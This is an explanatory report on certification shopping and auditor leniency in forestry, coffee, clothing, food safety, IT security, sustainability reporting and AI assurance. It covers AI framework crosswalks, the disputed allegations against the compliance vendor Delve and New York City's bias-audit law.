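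Simple averages would be misleading, because a strict certifier might attract the best-run forests and so report few violations, while a lenient one attracts the worst. Isman therefore adjusted for the characteristics of each forest, country and audit, and used a statistical model to allow for hidden differences between the companies that chose each certifier. With everything else equal, the least rigorous certifier reported only about a third as many violations as the most rigorous. Both used the same international core rules, so the gap is mostly in *a*, how fully assessors apply the rules.

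Companies valued this leniency. Isman conducted a survey in 24 languages of companies with certified forests and obtained 387 usable quotes for certification fees, which averaged about $9,400 a year. Isman estimates from a model that an average company would pay more than $4,000 extra for a certifier that reports one standard deviation fewer violations. Most violations are cheap to correct, for example by buying protective clothing, but a few require limits on logging that may cost over $100,000.

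Even so, companies changed certifiers in only 3 per cent of the yearly choices. They would pay roughly as much to avoid the trouble of switching as they would for leniency. Most certification shopping under the FSC label probably happens when a company picks its first certifier, so a researcher who looked only for switches would miss it.

These results show a wide gap between certifiers but not a decline over time, so they are not evidence of a race to the bottom. Oversight also puts some pressure on certifiers to be stricter. Assurance Services International, the FSC's accreditation body, inspected about 3 per cent of the audits, either by watching the certifier at work or by visiting the forest afterwards. Isman found that auditors reported about twice as many violations when an audit was inspected. Much as in Gujarat, auditors seem to report more when they expect someone to check.

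### What happens if the lenient certifiers have to leave?

A factory in Gujarat had to be audited, but a forest company can give up its FSC label. It can switch to PEFC, which Isman treats as less demanding, or go without a certificate. Stricter FSC audits therefore improve only the forests of companies that keep the label.

Suppose 100 certified forests each correct one violation a year. If stricter audits raised this to two but drove out 30 forests, the total would rise from 100 to 140. If still stricter audits raised it to three but drove out 60 in all, the total would fall to 120. Similarly, in Isman's model, raising the minimum level of rigour by up to about 250 per cent improved the total, but larger increases did more harm than good.

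An accreditation body can't simply set a certifier's rigour, but it can suspend a lenient certifier. In the model, suspending the most lenient one cuts participation by almost 6 per cent but raises the total number of reported violations, and therefore corrections, by 2.5 per cent. This implies about 9 per cent more corrections per remaining forest. Some of the suspended certifier's clients leave because switching is too much trouble. Others also care about things other than leniency, so they move to a certifier much stricter than the next most lenient one.

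The estimated gain to society is about $23 million, against a cost of almost $1 million to forest companies and certifiers. The estimate of the gain is the least secure part of the study because it relies on surveys of what consumers said they would pay for certified wood. The model also assumes that certifiers and companies respond to a suspension only through prices and the choice of certifier. The benefit could be larger if the remaining certifiers became stricter for fear of being suspended next.

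More corrections don't necessarily reduce the loss of tree cover. Isman cites several studies that compared certified forests with similar uncertified ones, and most found that certification had no significant effect on that loss. Certification may do more for things that can't be measured by satellite, such as workers' safety.

Tightening the written rules can also drive away companies that log the forests those rules are most meant to protect. In 2014 the FSC began to require certified companies to keep at least 80 per cent of their large undisturbed forests in a natural state. Isman and co-authors found that Russian logging areas containing such forest then became less likely to gain or keep an FSC certificate than areas without it. Where companies stayed certified, there were signs that the rule preserved undisturbed forest, but no measurable fall in tree loss.

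### Coffee labels with a shared core

Coffee's early labels mostly had different aims. Organic certification dealt with farm chemicals, Fairtrade with the income of small farmers, and Rainforest Alliance with tropical forests. Coffee companies later added their own standards. Many roasters wanted to buy from large plantations, which could not supply the shade-grown coffee some campaigners preferred. By 2013 there were at least eight major standards.

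*The Emergence of a Standards Market*, by Reinecke, Manning and Von Hagen, explains how so many coffee standards could survive together. Their owners converged on a common idea of how a credible standard should work, which the paper calls the "rules of the game", but kept distinct features that gave each standard a reason to exist. A farmer might find similar audit procedures under two labels but different rules on shade, pesticides or who may apply.

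Much of the shared core came from the ISEAL Alliance, an association of sustainability scheme owners that published a code in 2004 on how to write such standards. According to Turcotte and colleagues, Fairtrade, Rainforest Alliance and UTZ (a label that a coffee company had helped to found) later developed joint training and audits. Another newcomer, 4C, had to justify to ISEAL the need for another coffee standard. It presented itself as an entry level from which farmers could move up to a stricter label.

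Whether an entry-level label helps depends on whether its farms were previously uncertified or came from a stricter label. Suppose the strict label leads to ten improvements per farm and the entry-level one to three. If 50 uncertified farms join the entry-level label, there are 150 extra improvements. If 50 farms move down from the strict label, 350 are lost. Comparing the labels' written rules would not reveal either effect, because the rules stay the same in both cases.

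Fair Trade USA left the international Fairtrade organisation in 2011 because it wanted to certify large plantations as well as farmers' co-operatives. Supporters could see this as helping more workers, and opponents as dropping the requirement that made the label distinctive. Coffee labels adopted similar procedures but continued to differ in what they required. There is less evidence on strictness than for forests, since Turcotte and colleagues describe the company standards as less stringent but don't track requirements issue by issue.

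*The Rise of Buyer-Driven Sustainability Governance* (2017) found that the power of large buyers led to more company-owned standards and direct projects with farmers as alternatives to outside certification. A roaster that owns the standard can decide both what farmers must do and how to check that they do it. That can suit a buyer who knows its suppliers well, but a shopper can't easily tell a demanding company standard from a lax one. Some companies used both their own standards and outside certification. Starbucks, for example, kept its own standard and also sold Fairtrade coffee.

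### Clothing codes with better promises and looser checks

In the early 1990s, brands such as Levi's and Nike wrote codes of conduct for their suppliers after reports of poor conditions in clothing factories. Few critics trusted companies to enforce their own codes, so unions, campaigners and businesses set up shared ones. In *Minding their own business?*, Fransen (2010) studied eight organisations that regulated labour conditions in this way. Seven of them competed for the same clothing brands and retailers.

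The clothing labels gradually formed two blocs. The larger one appealed to retailers that compete on cost, left most of the responsibility with the factories, and relied on audits that businesses controlled. The smaller one worked mainly with fashion brands, gave unions and campaigners more say, and held the brands responsible for conditions at their suppliers.

Written labour rules generally became stricter as more companies adopted codes based on the standards of the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency. A 2006 deal between the Business Social Compliance Initiative (BSCI) and Social Accountability International (SAI) shows how competition could contribute to this. European retailers had created BSCI without unions or campaigners, who then refused to support it. BSCI wanted the credibility of SAI, an American organisation with unions and campaigners on its board. SAI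 risked losing European retailers to BSCI if it refused the deal.

Under the deal, BSCI made a living wage for workers a requirement rather than an aspiration and dropped a less demanding set of rules for beginners. Its members could now cite SAI's board as a source of authority without dealing with campaigners themselves. A global textile union and the labour group Maquila Solidarity Network left SAI's board over the deal. BSCI's written rules improved, but businesses still controlled the compliance checks.

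Fransen found that other organisations had also become more lenient in practice. They gave companies longer to comply and let them focus on some of their suppliers. The Fair Wear Foundation, one of the strictest, stopped making surprise visits to factories because its inspectors often couldn't get in, speak to managers or see the accounts without an appointment. The inspectors tried to limit cheating by waiting until they arrived to choose which workers to interview, but a factory that knows the date can still hide problems beforehand, as PIP did before its auditors arrived.

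These changes suggest a race to the bottom in practice, but they don't establish one. Fransen counts a code as stricter when unions and campaigners have more control over its enforcement. That measure is reasonable, but it doesn't show how many violations the inspectors found. Nobody re-inspected the factories the way researchers did in Gujarat. The organisations may also have become more lenient partly because experience showed that the original deadlines were unrealistic, and they did part with some members that made too little progress.

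Campaigners sometimes reversed the trend. After student protests and scandals at its members' suppliers, the American Fair Labor Association stopped letting companies make important decisions about monitoring in 2002 and began to publish more of its findings.

### Why the clothing codes did not merge

Five of the organisations and the Clean Clothes Campaign, a campaign network, tried to agree on a common code in a project called JO-IN, which began in 2004. One reason was that a factory supplying several brands could face repeated audits against slightly different rules. The US labour department had also complained about funding four American organisations with similar goals. The organisers left out the business-run codes, partly to separate approaches they considered credible from those they did not.

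After almost a year the participants agreed on a common code that included a living wage, but for use only in research in Turkish factories. Some of them, notably the Fair Labor Association, made no commitment to use it afterwards. The project might also have shown which organisation's inspections worked best, but an organisation that expected to do badly had little reason to take part. By the end of 2006 the project had dropped the comparison, and a Fair Wear representative said the trials were "not meant to be a beauty contest".

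Fransen's later article, *Why do private governance organizations not converge?* (2011), describes convergence in the clothing industry as "virtually absent" and attributes this to lasting political differences between the groups behind each code. By then the organisations had staff, members and public positions to protect, so they were less open to compromise than new ones would have been. Their written rules were already similar on child labour, forced labour and discrimination, but they still disagreed over living wages and over who should control the audits, and enforcement remained fragmented.

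### Who pays for having several labels

Duplicate audits cost money in all three industries, but they reduced the number of labels only in some. Turcotte and colleagues counted more than 20 standards in clothing, seven or eight in coffee and effectively two in forestry. They suggest the difference depends partly on who pays. Forest companies are often powerful and bore the costs themselves, so they had the motive and influence to bring national schemes together under PEFC. Clothing brands could pass the cost of extra audits to their factories, which had little power to object. Coffee farmers also had little power, but several scheme owners worried about how much certification cost the farmers.

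Three industries are too few to confirm this, and forestry differed in other ways. Environmental groups had united behind the FSC early, which left little room for a third label. Governments own most of the world's forests and had close ties to the national schemes, so they could help these schemes combine. In coffee, a German government agency pushed to create 4C, which added another standard before it joined the co-operation.

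Bodies set up to coordinate rival labels can become rivals too. In a 2015 article, Fransen argues that coalitions with different priorities set up these bodies, which may then reproduce the problem they were meant to solve. In the clothing industry, for example, large retailers including Tesco and Carrefour announced the Global Social Compliance Programme in 2007, within three years of JO-IN's launch. It also promised to end duplicate audits, but the retailers had negotiated it without unions or campaigners.

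## When have competing schemes merged or recognised one another?

Rival clothing codes never agreed on a common standard, but organisations in some other fields have reconciled or merged competing schemes. Large food retailers agreed to accept any scheme that met a common minimum, an approach called benchmarking. Governments that certify the security of IT products agreed to recognise one another's certificates. In sustainability reporting, several rule-writing bodies merged. All three arrangements made it easier to avoid repeating work, but there is much less evidence that they made the checks stricter.

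### A common minimum for food safety schemes

In the late 1990s, European supermarkets inspected their suppliers themselves or paid others to do it, so a factory with five big customers could face five audits on the same subject. After several food scares, retailers also expected new EU food law to hold them responsible for checking suppliers. In 2000 they set up the Global Food Safety Initiative (GFSI), now part of the Consumer Goods Forum, an industry body.

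GFSI sets requirements for the schemes that certify factories, much as PEFC does for national forest schemes. According to GFSI, a group of retailers wrote the first version of these requirements in 2001. In June 2007, eight retailers, including Tesco, Carrefour and Wal-Mart, agreed to accept certificates from any scheme that GFSI recognised. GFSI now recognises about a dozen scheme owners.

A handbook from GFSI (2024) describes how a scheme gains GFSI recognition. The scheme owner needs letters of support from at least three retailers, caterers or food manufacturers, and its certifiers need accreditation from a body in the international recognition arrangement. For each GFSI requirement, the owner cites the page and clause of its own rules that meet it. A GFSI reviewer marks each answer as aligned, partly aligned or not aligned, then spends one and a half to three days checking records at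 the owner's office. Once the owner has approved the text, GFSI publishes the results for four weeks of comment. Its steering committee then decides by consensus or, failing that, by a 75 per cent vote. A scheme whose rules need heavy rewriting can go straight to the committee without the office visit or the consultation, so outsiders may never hear about the weakest applications.

Recognised schemes face two desk reviews and an office audit every year. For a desk review, the reviewer picks at least five factory audits and asks for documents such as the report, the auditor's qualifications and the certifier's rules on rotating auditors. GFSI therefore looks at *a*, how fully assessors apply the rules, as well as *r*, the written rules. But routine monitoring relies on paperwork and doesn't include a second inspection of any factory, so it could easily miss an auditor who reports that a dirty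 plant is clean.

The sample is also small. If one audit in 20 were visibly careless, a random sample of five would include one only 23 per cent of the time. The reviewer can improve those odds by focusing on risky countries and on certifiers with poor records, as the handbook recommends.

Benchmarking can tighten every recognised scheme's rules at once. When GFSI publishes a new version of its requirements, recognised schemes have to apply for re-assessment within nine months. A scheme owner that tightened its rules alone might lose clients to a more lenient rival, but under benchmarking the rival has to tighten its rules too. Benchmarking does less for schemes that already exceed the minimum, because a supermarket that accepts any recognised certificate gives its suppliers no reason to pay for a stricter one.

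### Did factories face fewer audits?

GFSI says its requirements help to reduce duplicate audits, but it has an interest in saying so. A convincing test would compare the number of audits at each factory before and after the factory's customers began to accept recognised schemes. A factory that sold mainly to the eight retailers could plausibly have dropped several audits after 2007. But customers can still add their own demands or prefer one recognised scheme to another. Many large food manufacturers use FSSC 22000, which certifies management systems, while retailers have closer ties to BRCGS and IFS, which certify products and processes. A factory that supplies both kinds of customer may still need two certificates.

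Benchmarking has also created extra work. In the press release *Global Food Safety Initiative Sets First-Ever Benchmarking Requirements*, GFSI acknowledged that "increasingly complex and duplicated requirements" for auditors, including its own, were making it harder for certifiers to meet demand. Its solution was to recognise another set of bodies, which would register auditors as competent to work under all the schemes.

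A single standard might have removed more of the duplication. In 2007, at a meeting on private standards organised by the World Trade Organization and the UN's trade body, participants discussed a proposal for GFSI to adopt ISO 22000, an international food safety standard. Scheme owners opposed it because their own schemes would probably have become obsolete, and the retailers turned it down. GFSI rejected the idea again in 2020. Benchmarking may have increased the number of schemes, because recognition gives new scheme owners a way into the market.

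### The audits before two deadly outbreaks

In 2008 and 2009, salmonella in products from the Peanut Corporation of America made 714 people ill and may have contributed to nine deaths. In March 2008, the inspection firm AIB International had rated the company's plant in Blakely, Georgia, "superior". The company paid for the audit and knew when the auditor was coming. It had shipped products after its own tests found salmonella. In 2015, a federal court sentenced its former chief executive to 28 years in prison.

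Kellogg, one of the company's customers, had relied on AIB's audits. Nestlé had sent its own inspectors to Blakely in 2002 and declined to buy from the plant. Conditions could have changed in the six years between the two inspections, but the contrast fits the finding from clothing factories that auditors report fewer violations when the supplier pays.

In 2011, listeria in cantaloupes from Jensen Farms in Colorado killed 33 people. About a week before the first known illness, a subcontractor of the audit firm Primus Labs had given the farm's packing house a score of 96 per cent and a rating of "superior". The farm had recently switched to a washing system that didn't disinfect the water. The auditor noted this in the report, but it hardly affected the score.

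Neither audit used a scheme that GFSI had recognised. AIB applied its own inspection standard, and the Jensen Farms auditor used Primus Labs' own standard instead of PrimusGFS, a separate, GFSI-recognised scheme. The outbreaks are therefore not failures of benchmarking. They are also poor evidence for it, because nobody knows how a recognised scheme would have scored the same plants.

A common minimum might have helped more at Jensen Farms than at Blakely. The Jensen Farms auditor saw the problem but the scoring rules allowed it, so the weakness was largely in *r*. GFSI could in principle have required recognised schemes to fail a packing house that washed melons in untreated water. At Blakely, the company concealed its test results. A better-qualified auditor might have asked for them, but suppliers also choose and pay their certifiers under recognised schemes, and a dishonest company can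 hide records from any certifier.

Companies with recognised certificates have also had serious recalls since then. One of them, the Belgian company Greenyard, recalled frozen vegetables in 2018 after reports of nine deaths from listeria. These cases don't prove that the certificates are useless. If 80 per cent of plants held a certificate and it halved the risk of an outbreak, certified plants would still cause two-thirds of outbreaks because there are so many of them. A fair test would compare outbreak rates at similar plants with and without a certificate.

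GFSI responded to the loss of confidence in 2020 with a reform programme called "The Race to the Top". Two years later, the scheme owner IFS reported that it had asked Germany's competition authority to review whether the programme was legal. Large buyers that jointly set terms for certification can raise standards, but they risk breaking laws against co-ordination between companies.

### Why governments narrowed the Common Criteria agreement

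The Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as firewalls and smart cards. A laboratory examines the product, and a national certification body issues the certificate. Seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, indicate how thorough the examination was, so a product with a higher level isn't necessarily more secure. Under an arrangement from May 2000, members accepted one another's certificates up to EAL4, which meant a firewall maker could use one certificate in every member country.

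This saved vendors money, but it also let them choose which country certified their products. Suppose laboratories in country X reject 80 out of 100 faulty firewalls and those in country Y reject 40. If X accepts only its own certificates, 20 faulty firewalls get through. If X also recognises Y's certificates and every vendor has its firewalls tested in Y, 60 get through, even though X's laboratories are as strict as before.

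Vendors had a similar choice among laboratories. Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012), in *How Certification Systems Fail*, pointed out that the vendor selects and pays the laboratory and will want one that asks few questions. Governments could revoke a bad laboratory's licence, but Murdoch and colleagues knew of no government that had. Stricter laboratories complained that they had lost business.

They also examined a card-payment terminal sold as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation. A criminal could record customers' PINs by cutting a small hole in the case and attaching a paperclip to a wire inside. A licensed laboratory had evaluated the terminal for a British banking association, but no government certification body had taken part. The association called such devices "evaluated" instead of "certified", and few shopkeepers would have noticed the difference.

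In September 2012, the members announced in the CCRA Management Committee's *CCRA Vision Statement* (2012) that they would rely more on collaborative protection profiles, which are shared security requirements for one type of product, such as network equipment. Without a shared profile, a vendor has much more freedom to decide which security claims the laboratory will check. The committee expected profiles to make results more repeatable and comparable. It proposed to limit recognition to EAL2 for products evaluated without a shared profile, and two nations objected.

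*Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012), a blog post by atsec, a company that runs testing laboratories, was blunter, saying that some governments had apparently concluded they couldn't trust others' certificates at the levels they had been accepting. In atsec's *One year after the Vision Statement* (2013), Helmut Kurth blamed vague competence rules for laboratories and certification bodies, and weak supervision of both. Kurth also noted that after a year, none of the 119 protection profiles on the official website was a collaborative one.

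Kurth had spent 18 months helping to write a profile for operating systems. The participants agreed fairly easily on which security features a product needed, but hardly at all on how a laboratory should check them. One national body at first refused to let evaluators read the source code of open-source products, because this would make evaluations less comparable. A test that every laboratory can repeat may therefore be shallower than the one a skilled laboratory would choose. Kurth's firm sold that kind of skilled work, which may have influenced this view, but depth and comparability do conflict.

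The new arrangement took effect on 8 September 2014 with the EAL2 limit, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* from BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency. A transition period ran until September 2017. Countries could still issue certificates at higher levels, because the limit applied only to what they had to accept from abroad.

The agreement has continued to grow. Common Criteria's *News and Events* listed 36 participants in August 2025, though many accept certificates without issuing any. The United Kingdom stopped issuing certificates in 2019 but still accepts them. Its cybersecurity agency cited limited demand for certification and said evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant to security as a whole.

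A smaller group has integrated more closely. The EU based a common scheme, called EUCC, on an existing recognition agreement between European governments, according to the regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. EUCC covers levels above EAL2. Since March 2026, the older national schemes in the EU can't issue new certificates, and atsec describes EUCC as the only Common Criteria scheme with mutual recognition in the EU. Countries under one law and one set of supervisors have more reason to trust each other's certificates than 36 governments with a voluntary agreement do.

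### A merger in sustainability reporting

By 2020, a company that wanted to report on its climate risks or its treatment of workers could choose among frameworks from at least five organisations, and investors had trouble comparing the reports. In November 2021 the IFRS Foundation, which oversees the accounting rules used in most countries outside the United States, announced that it was creating the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB). The foundation absorbed the Climate Disclosure Standards Board in January 2022 and the Value Reporting Foundation, itself the product of a merger, that August. The ISSB published its first two standards in June 2023.

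The merger was easier because these bodies wrote mainly for investors. The Global Reporting Initiative, which writes for a wider audience, stayed independent, and the EU kept its own standards. The ISSB requires companies to report sustainability matters that could affect their financial prospects, while the EU also requires them to report their significant effects on people and the environment. A dye factory that polluted a river with little risk of a fine or lost sales might have nothing to report under the ISSB's standards, but the pollution would matter under the EU's.

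The two sets of standards remain separate in 2026. In 2024 the standard-setters published guidance on how to comply with both without collecting the same data twice, but the standards still differ in purpose. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed to narrow the EU's own regime by limiting mandatory reporting to companies with more than 1,000 employees and a turnover above €450 million.

Countries that use the ISSB's standards don't all require the same things, because each government decides which parts to make compulsory. Australia, for example, made the climate standard mandatory and left the general one voluntary. Companies also hire assurance providers to check their reports, since the ISSB doesn't do this itself. The merger therefore brought several sets of reporting requirements closer together but did little about assurance.

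### Documents that map AI frameworks to one another

The organisations behind AI frameworks have mostly taken a smaller step and published "crosswalks", which list the requirements of one framework beside the matching parts of another. In October 2023, NIST and Singapore's regulator IMDA published one for NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and AI Verify, and IMDA (2023) announced that the two "are aligned". *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes it as a guide to using one framework to meet the other's criteria. A later crosswalk, NIST (2025), covers generative AI, and AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) maps AI Verify to ISO/IEC 42001.

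NIST explains on its *Crosswalk Documents* page that listing a crosswalk doesn't imply endorsement or mean that either framework fully covers the other. Governments, companies and trade groups supply many of the crosswalks. NIST checks, among other things, that the documents describe its own framework accurately and don't advertise a product.

ISO and IEC are also working with the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, to reduce overlap between new standards. The three held a joint summit on AI standards in Seoul in December 2025 and have opened a shared database of AI standards. The database could help committees find an existing standard before they write another. But the three bodies don't certify AI systems, so their co-operation has little direct effect on how strict assessors are. Listing two standards in the database also doesn't establish that they are equivalent, just as AIUC-1's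 listing in the STAR registry doesn't make it equivalent to the other entries there.

### Why matching clauses can differ in stringency

Microsoft supplied the crosswalk on NIST's website between NIST's framework and the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. HITRUST, an American organisation that owns security certification schemes, has mapped its AI security requirements to the same standard. It cautions that these requirements "support but may not fully cover" the matching parts of ISO/IEC 42001. Those parts do not always fully cover HITRUST's requirements either.

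| Requirement | Matching parts of ISO/IEC 42001 | What a company could still lack |
|---|---|---|
| NIST: show that the system is safe and that the remaining risk is within the company's tolerance | Event logs, monitoring, verification and risk assessment | A result showing that the system is safe |
| NIST: evaluate fairness and bias and document the results | Assessing effects on individuals, groups and society | A measurement of how the system treats different groups |
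| HITRUST: evaluate security, for instance by simulating attacks | A paragraph on planning and controlling operations | An attack test |

Larkfield could meet the ISO/IEC 42001 side of the fairness row with a written assessment that names foreign accents as a risk, without ever measuring how many points the interview scorer takes off for them. NIST's version comes closer to requiring a measurement, but it doesn't set a maximum gap either.

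Suppose two other schemes do set a limit on the average gap between accents, with scheme A allowing three points and scheme B allowing ten. A crosswalk would put the two rules in the same row, even though a scorer with a nine-point gap fails A and passes B. Any scorer that meets A's limit also meets B's, but a table with two plain columns doesn't show which rule is stricter.

The matching entries can also differ greatly in breadth. AI Verify Foundation matches five ISO/IEC 42001 controls on resources, from data to staff, with a single AI Verify item. NIST (2023) matches one broad category of its framework with 17 AI Verify items under nine headings. A claim that a scheme "covers 90 per cent" of another's requirements could therefore mean very little, because one requirement may be a minor record-keeping rule and another a whole testing programme.

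Crosswalks are more useful when they report gaps. NIST (2025), a revised crosswalk to the international guidance on AI risk management, identifies a clause on communication and consultation that has no match in NIST's framework. Crosswalks can also contain mistakes. Microsoft's document uses the code B.2.2 for "AI policy" in several rows and for "Customers" in another, so a company that relied on it without checking the standard could prepare the wrong evidence.

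Even if two schemes word a rule identically, that shows only that *r* is the same for that rule. An accredited auditor might check compliance under one scheme while the developer checks its own compliance under the other, and a company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 may have excluded the matching control altogether.

GFSI's procedure is a better starting point for claiming that two schemes are equivalent, because its reviewer grades each match as full, partial or missing and then samples real audits. Reviewers of AI schemes could also record which rule in each matched pair is stricter. To compare *a* as well, they would have to put the same flawed systems through both schemes.

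## Is there evidence of certification shopping in AI and software?

Researchers could compare large numbers of records from car inspections in New York and pollution audits in Gujarat. AI certificates are newer, and most of what outsiders know about weak ones comes from accusations, warnings by people in the industry, and missing documents. Some of this is well documented, but the most serious claims are still allegations.

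### The allegations against Delve

Delve, an American start-up, sells software that helps companies through security assessments, chiefly ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, the accountants' report on a company's controls. Its clients include AI companies such as Lovable and Bland. Two students left MIT in 2023 to found Delve, and it soon reached a valuation of $300 million, according to *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) in The Tech, MIT's student newspaper.

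In March 2026, someone who worked for one of Delve's clients published an accusation against the company under the pseudonym DeepDelver. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, alleges that Delve wrote auditors' conclusions before any auditor had examined the evidence and produced identical reports for all its clients. It also alleges that, over six months, more than 99 per cent of those clients went through two audit firms that signed whatever they received. The accusation draws partly on leaked reports and a leaked spreadsheet, which DeepDelver says Delve had left open to the public.

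DeepDelver also describes buying the service. Delve first asked for $15,000, then $13,000. When the buyer seemed ready to go to a competitor, Delve cut the price to $6,000 and included ISO/IEC 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. The software then offered ready-made minutes of board meetings that had never happened and a standard list of ten risks, which the client could accept with a few clicks. A web page advertising the client's security could go live before anyone had done any work. When the team worried that this would never pass an audit, Delve allegedly replied that it had never failed one.

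Delve denied the accusations within days. According to its *Response to Misleading Claims*, independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue every final report, clients may bring their own auditor, and the ready-made documents are templates for each client to correct. Delve attributes the similarity between reports to the fixed lists of controls that most such platforms use.

Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, later conceded more, writing in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Kaushik said Delve was dropping some audit firms, offering every active customer a free second audit and halting any automation that touched auditors' work. The post also said the evidence suggested that the accuser was an attacker rather than a whistleblower, and had bought the service under false pretences,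 stolen data and mixed invented claims with selected screenshots.

The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Both describe ready-made minutes and risk lists, and in Delve's own account a draft report circulates before the auditors test the controls. It is ordinary for such a draft to describe the client's systems but not for it to contain the auditor's conclusions, and the main dispute is whether Delve's drafts did. Delve's explanation for the similar reports is also only partly convincing. Two companies can sensibly adopt the same rule for closing former employees' accounts, but if one has eight staff and the other 600, an auditor has little reason to test the same number of accounts at each.

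The Tech reported that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed the company from its public directory, and that one of the founders described this as "parting ways". Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* lists Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x among the clients that said they were moving to rival platforms. Neither fact shows that the reports were false, since investors and customers also leave companies when the association becomes embarrassing.

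The most relevant official response is a notice from the AICPA, the accountants' body that writes the rules for SOC 2, saying that it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor. The notice does not name the vendor, though the description fits Delve. The AICPA promises action against members who broke professional standards and says it may refer unlicensed firms to the state boards that regulate accountants. The notice announces no findings. In May, Fortune's *Greenboard raises $15.5 million Series A to keep compliance from slowing down* (2026) still referred to allegations.

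Even if every claim is true, this would be certification shopping only where clients chose leniency, for example by accepting invented meeting minutes to get a report faster, and not where they believed a real auditor had tested their controls. DeepDelver's team seems to have been in both positions. It says Delve misled it about the auditors, but also that it adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because it had no time to rewrite them.

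Customers further along the chain had no such choice. Corporate Compliance Insights mentions a listed company that reportedly cited a Delve-based SOC 2 report in its filings with the US securities regulator. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) points out that companies that relied on faulty reports may also be legally liable.

### Fast and cheap SOC 2 reports

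Accountants were worried about SOC 2 before anyone accused Delve. In February 2026, Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* described dozens of software vendors, some of which promise results in weeks or even hours. Most are not accounting firms and cannot sign a SOC 2 report, so some have built networks of accounting firms, often small ones, to sign for them. Grant Thornton's *What businesses need to know about SOC 2 developments* reported that the AICPA had also seen vendors list auditors who did not appear to be licensed.

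A vendor's network changes the auditor's incentives. An auditor that finds its own clients loses one fee if it offends one of them, but an auditor that gets 200 clients a year from a single vendor could lose them all by delaying or criticising too many reports, because the vendor can send the work elsewhere. The AICPA's ethics guidance reflects this concern. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* warns that an arrangement can threaten an auditor's independence if it limits their freedom to set the scope and timing, obtain evidence or report deficiencies.

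Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's working group on SOC 2, told the Journal of Accountancy that mid-sized firms face intense pressure on fees. Others in the trade described pressure to cut corners to keep up with high-volume rivals, which is how a race to the bottom works. But they gave no figures for how many reports are poor or whether the share is growing, and they have a commercial interest. One of them, who works for Schellman, a competitor of cheap auditors, said that any five reports from high-volume firms look the same apart from the client's logo. Vendors of SOC 2 tools say their products make the process more efficient and open it to more companies.

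Demand for cheap SOC 2 reports has grown because the requirement spreads from customer to supplier. A company with a report has to manage the risks from its own suppliers, and the simplest way is to ask them for reports too. McKenzie, in *Delve into compliance theatre*, describes such regimes as designed to be viral and argues that they created a market for cheap compliance. A ten-person start-up that needs the report to close one sale may care little about what the auditor finds.

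The AICPA has since issued SOC 2 guidance to its peer reviewers, the accountants who check other firms' work. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, examining one SOC 2 file is often not enough. If a firm's deadlines look unreasonable, the reviewer may compare about five jobs from different partners with one another and with earlier reports. Jobs that use identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for every client do not meet professional standards. If the AICPA published how many firms fail this comparison, there would be data to test the complaint about identical reports.

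Peer review of audit firms may not reassure buyers much. Scape, a Delve customer, noted in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* that its audit firm had been through AICPA peer review, but Scape still commissioned a second review from another firm.

### How two vendors can get the same clean report

SOC 2 reports can differ in value even when every auditor is honest. Suppose Larkfield and a rival, Brackwell (also invented), both promise to close a former employee's account within a day, and both miss the deadline one time in ten. Larkfield's auditor checks 25 former employees against the system's logs and has a 93 per cent chance of finding at least one late closure (1 − 0.9²⁵). Brackwell's auditor checks five and has a 41 per cent chance. An auditor who only asks the IT manager whether accounts are closed on time will probably find nothing. Brackwell is therefore much more likely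 to get a report with no exceptions, though its controls are no better.

The two reports might also cover different things. Larkfield's could include processing integrity, while Brackwell's covers only security, which is compulsory. If Brackwell's interview scorer runs on another company's model, SOC 2 lets Brackwell leave that supplier's controls out as long as the report discloses the omission. Neither auditor has a reason to test whether the scores are fair unless a client's own controls call for it.

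A careful reader of both full reports could spot most of these differences, but access to SOC 2 reports is restricted, and many buyers see only a badge on a website or a tick in a questionnaire. The AICPA objects to the word "certified", and an episode of its Journal of Accountancy podcast, *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, discusses why a SOC 2 report is not a certification. AI schemes that draw on SOC 2 can also end up relying on weak reports.

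### New York City's bias audits

The best-documented gap in AI assurance concerns hiring tools like Larkfield's. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool to hire or promote people unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

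The audit centres on the impact ratio. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor works out what share of each group scores above the median for all applicants, then divides it by the share for the most successful group. If 56 per cent of men and 42 per cent of women score above the median, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer may publish 0.75 and keep using the tool. The law also covers only sex, race and ethnicity. An interview scorer that marked down Polish accents could still have a good ratio, because most Polish applicants would count as white.

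For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked whether 391 employers had published audit reports or notices to applicants. They found 18 reports and 13 notices.

An employer without a published audit isn't necessarily breaking the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other factors, including a person's judgement. The employer decides whether this describes its own practice. Suppose one of Larkfield's customers commissions an audit and gets a ratio of 0.65. It can decide that its recruiters give the CV as much weight as the score, so the law doesn't apply, and leave the audit unpublished. Outsiders then can't tell it apart from an employer with no hiring software. Wright and colleagues call this ambiguity "null compliance".

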